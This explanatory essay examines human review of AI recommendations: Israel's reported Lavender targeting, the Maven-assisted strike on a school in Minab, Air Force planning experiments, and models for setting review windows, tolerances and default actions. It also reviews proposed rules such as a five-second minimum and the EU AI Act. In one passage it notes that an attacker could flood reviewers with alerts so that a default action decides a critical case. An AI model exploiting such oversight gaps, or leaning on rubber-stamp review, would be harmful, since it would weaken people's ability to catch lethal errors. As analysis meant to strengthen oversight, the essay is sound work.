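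In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He cited six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

According to the officers, the military approved wide use of Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names suggested that about 90% were correct. The main check left before an attack on a suspected junior militant was that the person was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men.

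That check can be quick but miss most mistakes. Suppose 10 in every 100 people marked are not militants, and two of those 10 are women. The reviewer removes the two women and approves 98 people, eight of whom are wrongly marked. Spending two minutes on the same question would give the same result. To catch the other eight, the reviewer would have to look at why Lavender marked them.

The workload alone doesn't explain the 20 seconds either. At that speed, 50 targets take less than 17 minutes. If reviewing them was the officer's only task, he could have spent almost ten minutes on each in an eight-hour shift. He may have had other duties, but his account suggests that the procedure required very little review.

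The officers also described a second system, which signalled when a marked person entered his family home. Sometimes the attack came hours later, after the person had left. In those cases, a reviewer who had correctly confirmed his identity would still have approved a strike on a house he was no longer in.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition of a target.

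The Guardian published the same six officers' accounts on the same day, so its article isn't independent confirmation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's list of military AI systems includes Lavender, but that entry relies on outside reporting and research, so it isn't independent confirmation either. Still, six people with direct experience are stronger evidence than one leak, and the military's reply mostly describes what analysts are required to do, whereas the officers described what they did. Records of when analysts opened and approved each target could show how long the reviews took, but Israel hasn't released any.

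### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the toll at at least 168.

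The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated the two by about 2016, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The US list still described the site as a Guard facility. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) summarises early reports that a preliminary inquiry had traced the mistake to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

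Most of what is known about the fuller inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* repeats that account and doesn't add a second source. The officials described several failures:

| Possible failure | What officials or reporters have described | What is not established |
| --- | --- | --- |
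| Stale data | The database entry was years out of date. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main database | Why nobody corrected the entry |
| AI output | The site went into Maven with its old description and came out as a recommended target for the first day | How the software ranked it, and whether it had any recent evidence about the site |
| Human review | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Who approved the target, how long they spent on it and what they looked at |

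The stale data is the best supported of the three. There is no public evidence that Maven misread an image or invented anything, and Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Maven may have worked as designed but relied on a false description. But if a system recommends targets without checking how old its information is, people have to check. Some of them apparently thought the software was doing it, and the officials couldn't explain why.

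The time pressure came from the Trump administration, which wanted an overwhelming first strike, and this left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one.

A basic check would have been feasible. If an analyst spends five minutes looking at a recent satellite image of each target, 1,000 targets take 83 hours. That is just over eight hours each for ten people, or about two working weeks for the one person left on Centcom's team. Five minutes may be enough to notice a playground, though not to assess civilian harm properly. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school. The officials are unsure whether a specialist review would have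 raised doubts about the site.

More reviewers may not have helped if they all relied on the same entry. A US target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If four reviewers each independently catch half of all errors, together they catch about 94%. But if all four only read the same false description, the last three add no protection. A lawyer could correctly conclude that bombing a Guard facility is legal and still approve an attack on a school that the entry describes as one. Exact coordinates wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

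A person familiar with the matter said that since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that they have already caught some. These functions may find old entries that tired people miss. They also make the staff's earlier assumption partly true, which could lead staff to check less.

UN investigators concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Their report isn't binding, and the US hasn't publicly accepted responsibility.

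The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials say the investigation has been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. Lebanon24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarizes an Atlantic article, says the report was still unpublished nine months into the war.

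In a letter described in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two senior House Democrats raised the possibility that the military had acted on the "faulty advice of an AI chatbot". No public account shows that a chatbot selected the school, though the language models in Maven could have played some part.

### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and Air Force programmers brought AI tools to a battle laboratory in Las Vegas, where officers worked through simulated combat problems. The Air Force compared the officers' performance with and without the tools. The tools proposed courses of action, such as which weapon to use against a given target, but didn't decide who or what was a legitimate target.

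The Air Force reported that in the second experiment, the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two of the tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem, so in practice the software must also choose which few to show, and the reviewer can't tell whether it left out a better one.

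After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes to produce their solutions and that 48% of their options were workable and tactically valid. The machines were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid. The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against human performance in general. But the gap is large, and the low human score is a reason not to assume that plans made without AI are sound.

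A less favourable result came from an Air Force experiment that Major General Robert Claude described in September 2025. He said people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while an AI wrote ten in about eight seconds. The AI was about 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans weren't workable.

These results measure how well people and machines produce plans. To know how well its officers review those plans, a military needs to measure how often they catch unworkable ones. Even the 97% tool would produce nine bad options among 300. If one of them reaches the top of the list, the outcome depends on whether a hurried officer spots it, and the published scores can't be used to estimate how often officers do.

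### Does speed give people more time to judge?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. They warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The witness list included no serving commander, so nobody testified on behalf of the people who use these systems.

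Commanders argue that AI gives people more time to think by taking over the clerical work that used to fill most of their day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI can turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff once spent 97% of their time collecting data and only about 3% analysing it.

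This is plausible, and the Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot operators had seen on one screen what other units already knew. But an organisation can use the time it saves either to review targets more carefully or to attack more of them. Suppose a team works 700 minutes a day and spends 60 minutes preparing each target and 10 reviewing it, so it completes ten. Software cuts preparation to 5 minutes. If the team still completes ten targets, it can spend 65 minutes reviewing each. If it keeps the 10-minute review, it completes 46. If commanders want 100 targets a day, the team has 2 minutes to review each.

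Cukor's percentages give a rough estimate of how analysis capacity changed in the 18th Airborne Corps. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. A team of 20 that spends no time collecting data has a third of that capacity, so if it produced as many targets as before, each would get a third as much human analysis. The fraction isn't reliable, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about this particular unit, and some of the 2,000 surely did other jobs. The conclusion that each target would get less analysis is more reliable, because the 99% cut in staff is larger than the 97% of working time that better software could save.

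CSIS states that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it supports this by describing how the software works, not by citing error rates. The proposed five-second minimum before a lethal attack wouldn't settle the disagreement, since every review time reported here is already longer.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the US military's early use of its Maven AI software in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the US also relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and attacked far more often. The fairest comparison would be civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, under the same rules.

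## How should a window and a tolerance be chosen?

An organisation can choose its review window and accuracy tolerance by first working out, for the action in question, how large an error would do harm and how late a decision would still help. It then divides the time before that deadline between the software, which could use it to take more accurate measurements, and the reviewer, who could use it to check the recommendation. It also has to plan for slow reviewers and busy hours, and decide what happens when nobody answers.

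### Dividing the time between software and reviewer

In an invented example, software uses sound to locate leaks in a buried gas pipe and recommends which section to shut off. Each section is 200 metres long and the leak is in the middle of one, so if the estimated location is off by more than 100 metres, the software recommends the wrong section. This sets the distance in the tolerance, but not the percentage of cases that must fall within it.

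A higher percentage takes more time. The software gets a reading every 10 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 100 metres along the pipe. Averaging *n* independent readings reduces that to 100/√*n* metres. The gas becomes dangerous 120 seconds after the leak starts, and the valves take 40 seconds to close, which leaves 80 seconds for the readings and the review.

The last two columns apply the earlier search formula, where κ is the average time a reviewer needs to find an error.

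| Readings | Wrong section recommended | Review window | Wrong section shut, κ = 20 s | Wrong section shut, κ = 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4.6% | 40 s | 0.62% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 20 s | 0.53% | 0.19% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 0 s | 0.47% | 0.47% |

If reviewers need 20 seconds on average to find an error, it hardly matters whether the time goes to more readings or to review. But the company does far better to stop after four readings and let reviewers check if they need only 10 seconds. It therefore can't choose a sensible tolerance until it has timed its reviewers.

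But if the software is analyzing sound from a different pipe under the same street, eight readings will give the same wrong answer, and only the reviewer has any chance of noticing. That is a reason to keep some review time even if κ is 20 seconds. If the reviewer has nothing to compare the recommendation with, however, a 40-second review catches no errors, and 4.6% of the recommendations shut the wrong section. Tolerances should be tightest for errors that reviewers can't detect.

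### Allowing for slow reviewers

Since review times vary, a designer should start from the share of reviews that must finish in time. In another invented example, railway staff confirm whether a photograph shows a person on the track. Their review times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is 3.4 seconds, and about 40% of reviews take longer than that.

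The time within which a given share of reviews finishes is

*t* = *m* · exp(*zσ*)

where *m* is the median, *σ* the logarithmic standard deviation and *z* the matching point on the normal distribution (1.645 for 95%, 2.326 for 99%). This gives 6.8 seconds for 95% of reviews and 9.6 seconds for 99%. If *σ* were 0.7, the median would still be 3 seconds, but the other two figures would rise to 9.5 and 15.3. Reducing the variation between reviewers, for example with a simpler screen, can therefore matter as much as speeding up the typical one.

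The slowest reviews are hard to measure because they are rare. A trial of 100 reviews has a 37% chance of including none of the slowest 1%. The trial should include night shifts and interruptions, which a controlled demonstration leaves out.

The time people take to recognise a wrong recommendation is a more useful figure than the median time for all reviews. If 95% of recommendations are correct and staff approve those at a glance, the median mostly reflects those quick approvals. Measuring how long staff take to recognise a wrong recommendation requires showing them some.

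Execution times vary too. If execution in the railway example followed the same distribution as review, adding the two 95th-percentile times would give 13.7 seconds. But the two steps are seldom slow together, so 95% of cases would finish both in under 12 seconds. Adding the two times is safer if something such as a tired crew slows both steps.

### Matching reviewers to the number of cases

A window that is long enough for one case may be too short when cases arrive together. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the basic condition:

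*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total available time. If 50 alerts an hour need two minutes each, that is 100 minutes of review an hour, so a single reviewer has to skip some alerts or give each one less attention.

Naito developed the inequality for patent offices, courts and peer review, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about how institutions work. The arithmetic applies to any reviewer, but the remedy is less suited to time-critical decisions. Naito would cap reviewers' hours and carry unfinished cases over to the next period, and although a patent application can wait a week, an alert with a five-minute window would expire in that time.

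Meeting the condition isn't enough for urgent cases, because they arrive irregularly. Queueing theorists call the simplest model M/M/1: cases arrive at random, review times are exponentially distributed (mostly short, with a few long ones), and one reviewer takes the cases in order. If λ cases arrive per minute and the reviewer can complete μ per minute, the share that the reviewer doesn't finish within *T* minutes of arrival is

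exp(−(μ − λ)*T*)

For an invented control room with one-minute average reviews and a five-minute window:

| Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Cases that miss the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8% | 1% |
| 24 | 40% | 5% |
| 30 | 50% | 8% |
| 40 | 67% | 19% |
| 50 | 83% | 43% |

All five rows satisfy Naito's inequality. When a reviewer is idle for half the shift, 8% of cases are already late, though a manager who sees the idle time may want to assign more work. Keeping late cases to 1% requires leaving the reviewer idle more than 90% of the time.

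Adding a second reviewer can cut the share of missed cases by far more than half. At 50 cases an hour, one reviewer would miss 43%, while two taking cases from one queue would miss about 1%. Sharing the queue also helps. If 100 cases arrive an hour, two reviewers with separate queues of 50 each would miss 43%, but with a shared queue they would miss about 21%.

The model is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the reviewer finishes expired cases before starting fresh ones. Real control rooms can discard expired cases, and they would also do better if reviews varied less in length. But real alerts tend to cluster, since one storm or attack sets off many at once, and this makes queues worse.

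Hiring may not keep up if the number of outputs keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. An organisation that controls its own software can limit the load instead, by merging duplicate alerts or raising the alert threshold. To set the limit, Naito suggests plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and staying below the point where errors start to rise.

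### When is another second of review worth it?

A longer review catches more errors but delays correct actions too. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of recommendations are wrong, an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, each second of delay costs 0.1 units, and reviewers take 20 seconds on average to find an error. The expected cost of a review lasting *t* seconds is

*pH* · exp(−*t*/κ) + *dt*

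where *p* is the share of wrong recommendations, *H* the harm per error and *d* the cost of delay per second. With no review, the cost is 5 units. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best review time:

*t** = κ · ln(*pH* / κ*d*)

which is 20 × ln(2.5), or about 18 seconds. The reviewer then catches 60% of the errors, and the expected cost is 3.8 units. A longer review would catch more, but the delay would cost more than it saved.

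The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best review time | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 s | 60% |
| 10% of recommendations are wrong | 32 s | 80% |
| 2% or fewer are wrong | 0 s | 0% |
| An error does 1,000 units of harm | 64 s | 96% |
| Delay costs 0.2 units a second | 4.5 s | 20% |
| Errors take 10 s to find on average | 16 s | 80% |
| Errors take 40 s to find on average | 9 s | 20% |
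| Reviewers can't see half of the errors | 4.5 s | 10% |

The best time falls when errors become harder to find, because each second of checking then finds fewer of them. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best time never exceeds about 18.4 seconds, however easy or hard the errors are to find. So when errors are hard to find, the organisation should spend its money on better evidence for the reviewer before it considers a longer window.

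The result in the 2% row depends on how much harm each error causes. If each error causes 1,000 units of harm, review is worthwhile as long as more than 0.2% of recommendations are wrong. So even a very accurate system can need a reviewer if its rare errors are serious enough.

These figures don't include the harm reviewers do by rejecting good advice. If they reject 5% of the correct recommendations and each rejection does 20 units of harm, that adds 0.95 units of harm per recommendation. The original 18-second review saves only 1.17 units, so the net benefit would be just 0.22.

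A steady loss per second also doesn't describe a hard deadline, after which the action is useless. The designer should calculate the best review time first and then check that it falls before the deadline. Since reviewers vary, the designer should treat 18 seconds as the median review time. With the same spread as in the railway example, a team would then need a window of about 42 seconds to finish 95% of its reviews.

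Nobody has a precise figure for the harm of a wrong arrest or a missed stroke, and measured catch rates come mostly from laboratory tasks. The calculation is still useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it. If a manager wants reviews to last five seconds, colleagues can ask what error rate or harm from delay would make five seconds the best choice.

### Choosing the default action

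In the control room with 50 cases an hour, the default action decides 43% of them, so it needs as much thought as the review itself. Let *q* be the share of expired cases in which the recommendation is wrong, *W* the harm if a wrong recommendation takes effect, and *M* the harm if a correct one doesn't. The system should act without an answer if

(1 − *q*)·*M* > *q*·*W*

*q* should be the error rate among expired recommendations. This may be higher than the overall error rate, because some cases expire when they puzzle the nurse. Suppose a pump's software recommends an urgent dose of a drug. Giving a wrong dose does 50 units of harm, and withholding a correct one does 10. If 5% of the expired recommendations are wrong, the expected harm is 9.5 units from withholding the dose and 2.5 from giving it, so the pump should give it. If 20% are wrong, the expected harm is 8 units from withholding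 and 10 from giving, so the pump should wait.

Cases that expire while waiting in a queue may be no harder than the others. The organisation should therefore record whether anyone opened a case before it expired. It might need two defaults, one for cases nobody opened and one for cases a reviewer opened but couldn't settle.

There is often a third option besides acting and doing nothing. If software recommends an emergency stop for a train and nobody answers, the train could slow to a speed at which its driver can stop within sight of an obstacle. This delays the train by a few minutes and gives a person time to look. An automated car does something similar when it stops in its lane because its driver hasn't responded. It makes sense to look for such an action before choosing between approval and a veto.

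The inequality shouldn't be the only test for irreversible actions, because *q* is an estimate. A hospital that learns the true figure is higher can't withdraw a dose it has injected, though it could restart one it had withheld. An attacker may also be able to affect *q* by flooding the reviewers with alerts, so that the default decides the case that matters. If the default is to act, that is enough to trigger the action.

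### Limits set in advance

Sometimes no window will let a reviewer check the recommendation, because the deadline leaves less time than most reviewers need or because the reviewer has no evidence to check it against. A person can still make a decision that matters by setting limits earlier on what the system may do.

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US general Eric Wesley and the defence executive Aaron Poynton describe a commander authorising a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour within a defined area. The commander also sets the target characteristics, the confidence the software must reach and the procedure for aborting, and the system records every action. Wesley and Poynton argue that these decisions can involve more judgement than a final click by someone who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond.

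They are right that the click may be worth little, but the commander needs to know how many mistakes the limits permit. Wesley and Poynton mention experimental software that identified objects with about 98.8% accuracy, and contrast it with a soldier who could qualify as a tank gunner with 80% on flash cards. Suppose 200 harmless vehicles drive through the area during the hour, and the software has an independent 1.2% chance of mistaking each one for a target. It would make 2.4 mistakes on average, with a 91% chance of at least one. That chance would be below 5% only if no more than four harmless vehicles drove through.

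A gunner who was right 80% of the time would do far worse with the same traffic, so this doesn't show that people are safer. Demanding higher confidence would also reduce the mistakes, though the weapon would miss more real targets. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to judge the authorisation. The commander also needs a traffic count, and has to decide during planning how many mistakes are acceptable.

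The count can go out of date, because a road that was empty in the morning may be full of refugees by noon. The authorisation should therefore expire quickly, and someone should watch for changes that would invalidate it. The area also has to resemble the places where the developers tested the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reports that Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on Middle Eastern data and was of little use in Ukraine until engineers added local satellite images. According to Oliverio, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers at the September 2026 congressional hearing on military AI to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

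Governments disagree about whether early human decisions are enough. UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2025 covered whether control exercised before a system selects its target could suffice in some situations. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded a campaign against such weapons, agreed that absolute human control isn't required. The US government prefers flexible levels of human judgement to rigid new standards, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

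The idea is less controversial in cyber defence. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* cites an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use by attackers fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. A company could, for example, let its software disconnect any office laptop that shows suspicious activity, since a mistake would lose somebody an hour's work, but require approval before the software disconnects the payroll server.

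### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. *Hands on the Trigger* calls this the "Human in the Loop Delay Minima". Operational commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, and Congress would be notified. The rule would not cover defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay. ARI's examples are devices that protect vehicles from incoming rockets and systems that shoot down shells and mortar rounds.

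ARI bases the number on three findings. People can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds, their understanding improves until about seven, and a ten-second delay in updating positions harms identification. The last finding concerns an old map and doesn't limit how long a reviewer may think. The first two rest mainly on Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

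Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, each lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. The number of cars they placed became more accurate as clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and the positions became more accurate up to about 12 seconds. Their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

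None of the clips lasted 5 seconds, so the study can't show what people understand in that time. It also didn't find a clear minimum at 3 seconds. In a pilot with seven people, 3 seconds was the shortest time after which anyone felt ready to take over, and 12 seconds was generally enough. As viewing time rose from 3 to 7 seconds, participants improved only slightly at counting cars, placing them and judging their speeds, but they reproduced the overall pattern noticeably better. Lu and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend a general lead time, because the time needed depends so much on the traffic. They also warned that their results may underestimate the time needed, since the participants were alert, had nothing else to do and knew what they would be asked.

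The participants also didn't have to find a machine's mistake. Lu and colleagues describe a closer comparison, a simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues. Drivers taking over from automation needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control all along.

ARI's other evidence is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. *Hands on the Trigger* states that the operator had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. Neither figure supports a five-second rule. A minute is already twelve times the proposed minimum, and *Hands on the Trigger* itself argues that people can't process and override a recommendation in just under ten seconds, which would make five seconds too short. The crew also believed they were firing at an incoming missile, so ARI's exclusion for defensive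 systems might well have applied.

A second Patriot accident in the same war supports the proposal better. After the Tornado was shot down, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. Someone who sees an unexpected launch countdown can recognise the mistake at once, without investigating the target. A five-second pause could plausibly have stopped that launch if the screen had shown the countdown and the rule had applied to Patriot.

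That accident required only a quick response, but checking whether the software has identified the right target takes longer. If errors take 20 seconds on average to find, a person who looks for five seconds finds 22% of them. If only two of those seconds are left after noticing and reading the alert, the person finds about 10%. With the railway staff's review times, 15% of reviewers wouldn't have answered within five seconds.

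ARI accepts much of this objection. It describes five seconds as the lower end of the range in which judgement is possible, and says that operators need not only time but also training and a screen that shows the basis for the recommendation. Commanders could require a longer window. But manufacturers might treat the legal minimum as the design target, so that a system with a five-second countdown counts as supervised even if its operator can check very little.

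The proposal also needs a clearer default action. *Hands on the Trigger* says that the rule would turn autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, which wait for a person's approval. But a "minimum decision window before autonomous lethal engagement" could mean that the weapon fires after five seconds unless somebody objects. On that reading, a distracted operator authorises an attack by doing nothing. The law's wording on this point would matter more than whether the window is four or six seconds.

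Critics of mandatory review say it would slow US forces. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed. The Cipher Brief says human review could be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Wesley and Poynton warn that restraint may leave American forces slower and more vulnerable without reducing harm.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of attack. Five seconds makes no practical difference when the target is a building on a list that staff prepared over hours or days. It could matter a great deal when two vehicles see each other at the same moment. Against a swarm, the number of operators may matter more than the delay. One person who spends five seconds on each of 60 drones needs five minutes, but 60 operators working in parallel need only five seconds. The waiver would help in such cases. But if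 commanders can waive the rule for every mission against a capable enemy, the rule will mainly apply to missions where a five-second delay was never a problem.

The most useful part of the proposal may be its requirement that a commander justify removing human approval, which is otherwise the default. That requirement would be worth having even if the evidence for a five-second window is weak, and it would leave a record of who decided that a mission needed a waiver.

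Congress has been considering other ways to keep people involved. A Senate committee adopted a measure meant to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Making someone responsible doesn't give that person time to check anything. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the law's first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't come from AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

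A second source helps with wrong targets more directly than a delay does, because the reviewer can check the target against it. But the source would have to be recent as well as independent of AI. The database entry that described the school in Minab as a military site was years old, and nothing suggests that an AI wrote it. Under a rule that required only a non-AI source, that entry might have counted as verification.

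## How are windows and tolerances checked?

An organisation can check a review window by timing rehearsals, and an accuracy tolerance by comparing reported positions with surveyed ones. It can check its reviewers by giving them recommendations it knows are wrong. The main laws and policies on human oversight mostly leave these measurements and the pass marks to the organisation.

### The EU AI Act

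Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in policing, hiring and medical devices. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

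Article 14 does not set a length for the review window. A provider could offer 60 seconds or five, but would have to justify either as effective. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no tolerance, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, so a buyer has a figure to test. Car regulators, by contrast, approve an automated lane keeping system only if it meets fixed times. Under the US rule on clinical software, a lack of time is a reason to deny an exemption.

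The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are the fields where such systems are most likely to be used under time pressure. The system's logs must identify the people who verified a match but needn't show how long each person spent checking it.

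A second person may add less than it seems. Suppose half of all wrong matches are easy to spot and half are hard, and that any one reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then catches 50% overall. Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots would together catch 75%. But these two struggle with the same faces, so they catch 59%, even if they never speak to each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the general formula, which goes back to work on software faults in the 1980s:

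P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two people's average miss rates, and the covariance measures how strongly they tend to miss the same cases. In the example, it raises the share of errors that both miss from 25% to 41%.

The EDPS describes two ways to arrange a second check. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both people decide at the same time without seeing each other's answer, so neither influences the other. Parallel checks also suit short windows better, because two 20-second reviews take 20 seconds instead of 40.

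The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A technical standard could make compliance with Article 14 easier to test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A draft doesn't give a provider that presumption, and slow progress on the standards was one reason for postponing the duties.

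### What the data protection supervisor advises

The 2025 EDPS guidance, which is advisory and offers no legal interpretation, recommends giving reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time" but does not specify how much. It is more specific about what an outside auditor should examine: how far operators depend on the system's answers, whether they have enough time and information to intervene, and whether they would do better to record their own judgement before seeing the system's.

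EDPS adds that organisations can make review useless without changing the time window. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating each debt notice, but many processed notices without a proper review because managers had set targets for the number issued. More time per notice would have changed little under those targets. An audit of review time therefore has to include reviewers' targets.

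### Human judgement over weapons

US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" in seconds or require a person to approve each shot.

The testing requirements are more concrete. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and include clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development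 and again before fielding. That review generally doesn't cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve, the kind that produced the target list for Iran.

No revised edition of the directive appears to have come out in 2026.

The Pentagon also has a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which cover oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the tenets that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published on 14 October 2026. She pointed out that a memo doesn't have the force of a department instruction. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete.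 The working council where staff share problems and solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and results from ten selected projects out of more than 300 can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole department. But a catch rate or a count of expired cases comes only from monitoring a system in use, so a project without monitoring won't have either.

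GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In explaining the outcome, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that members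 decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text.

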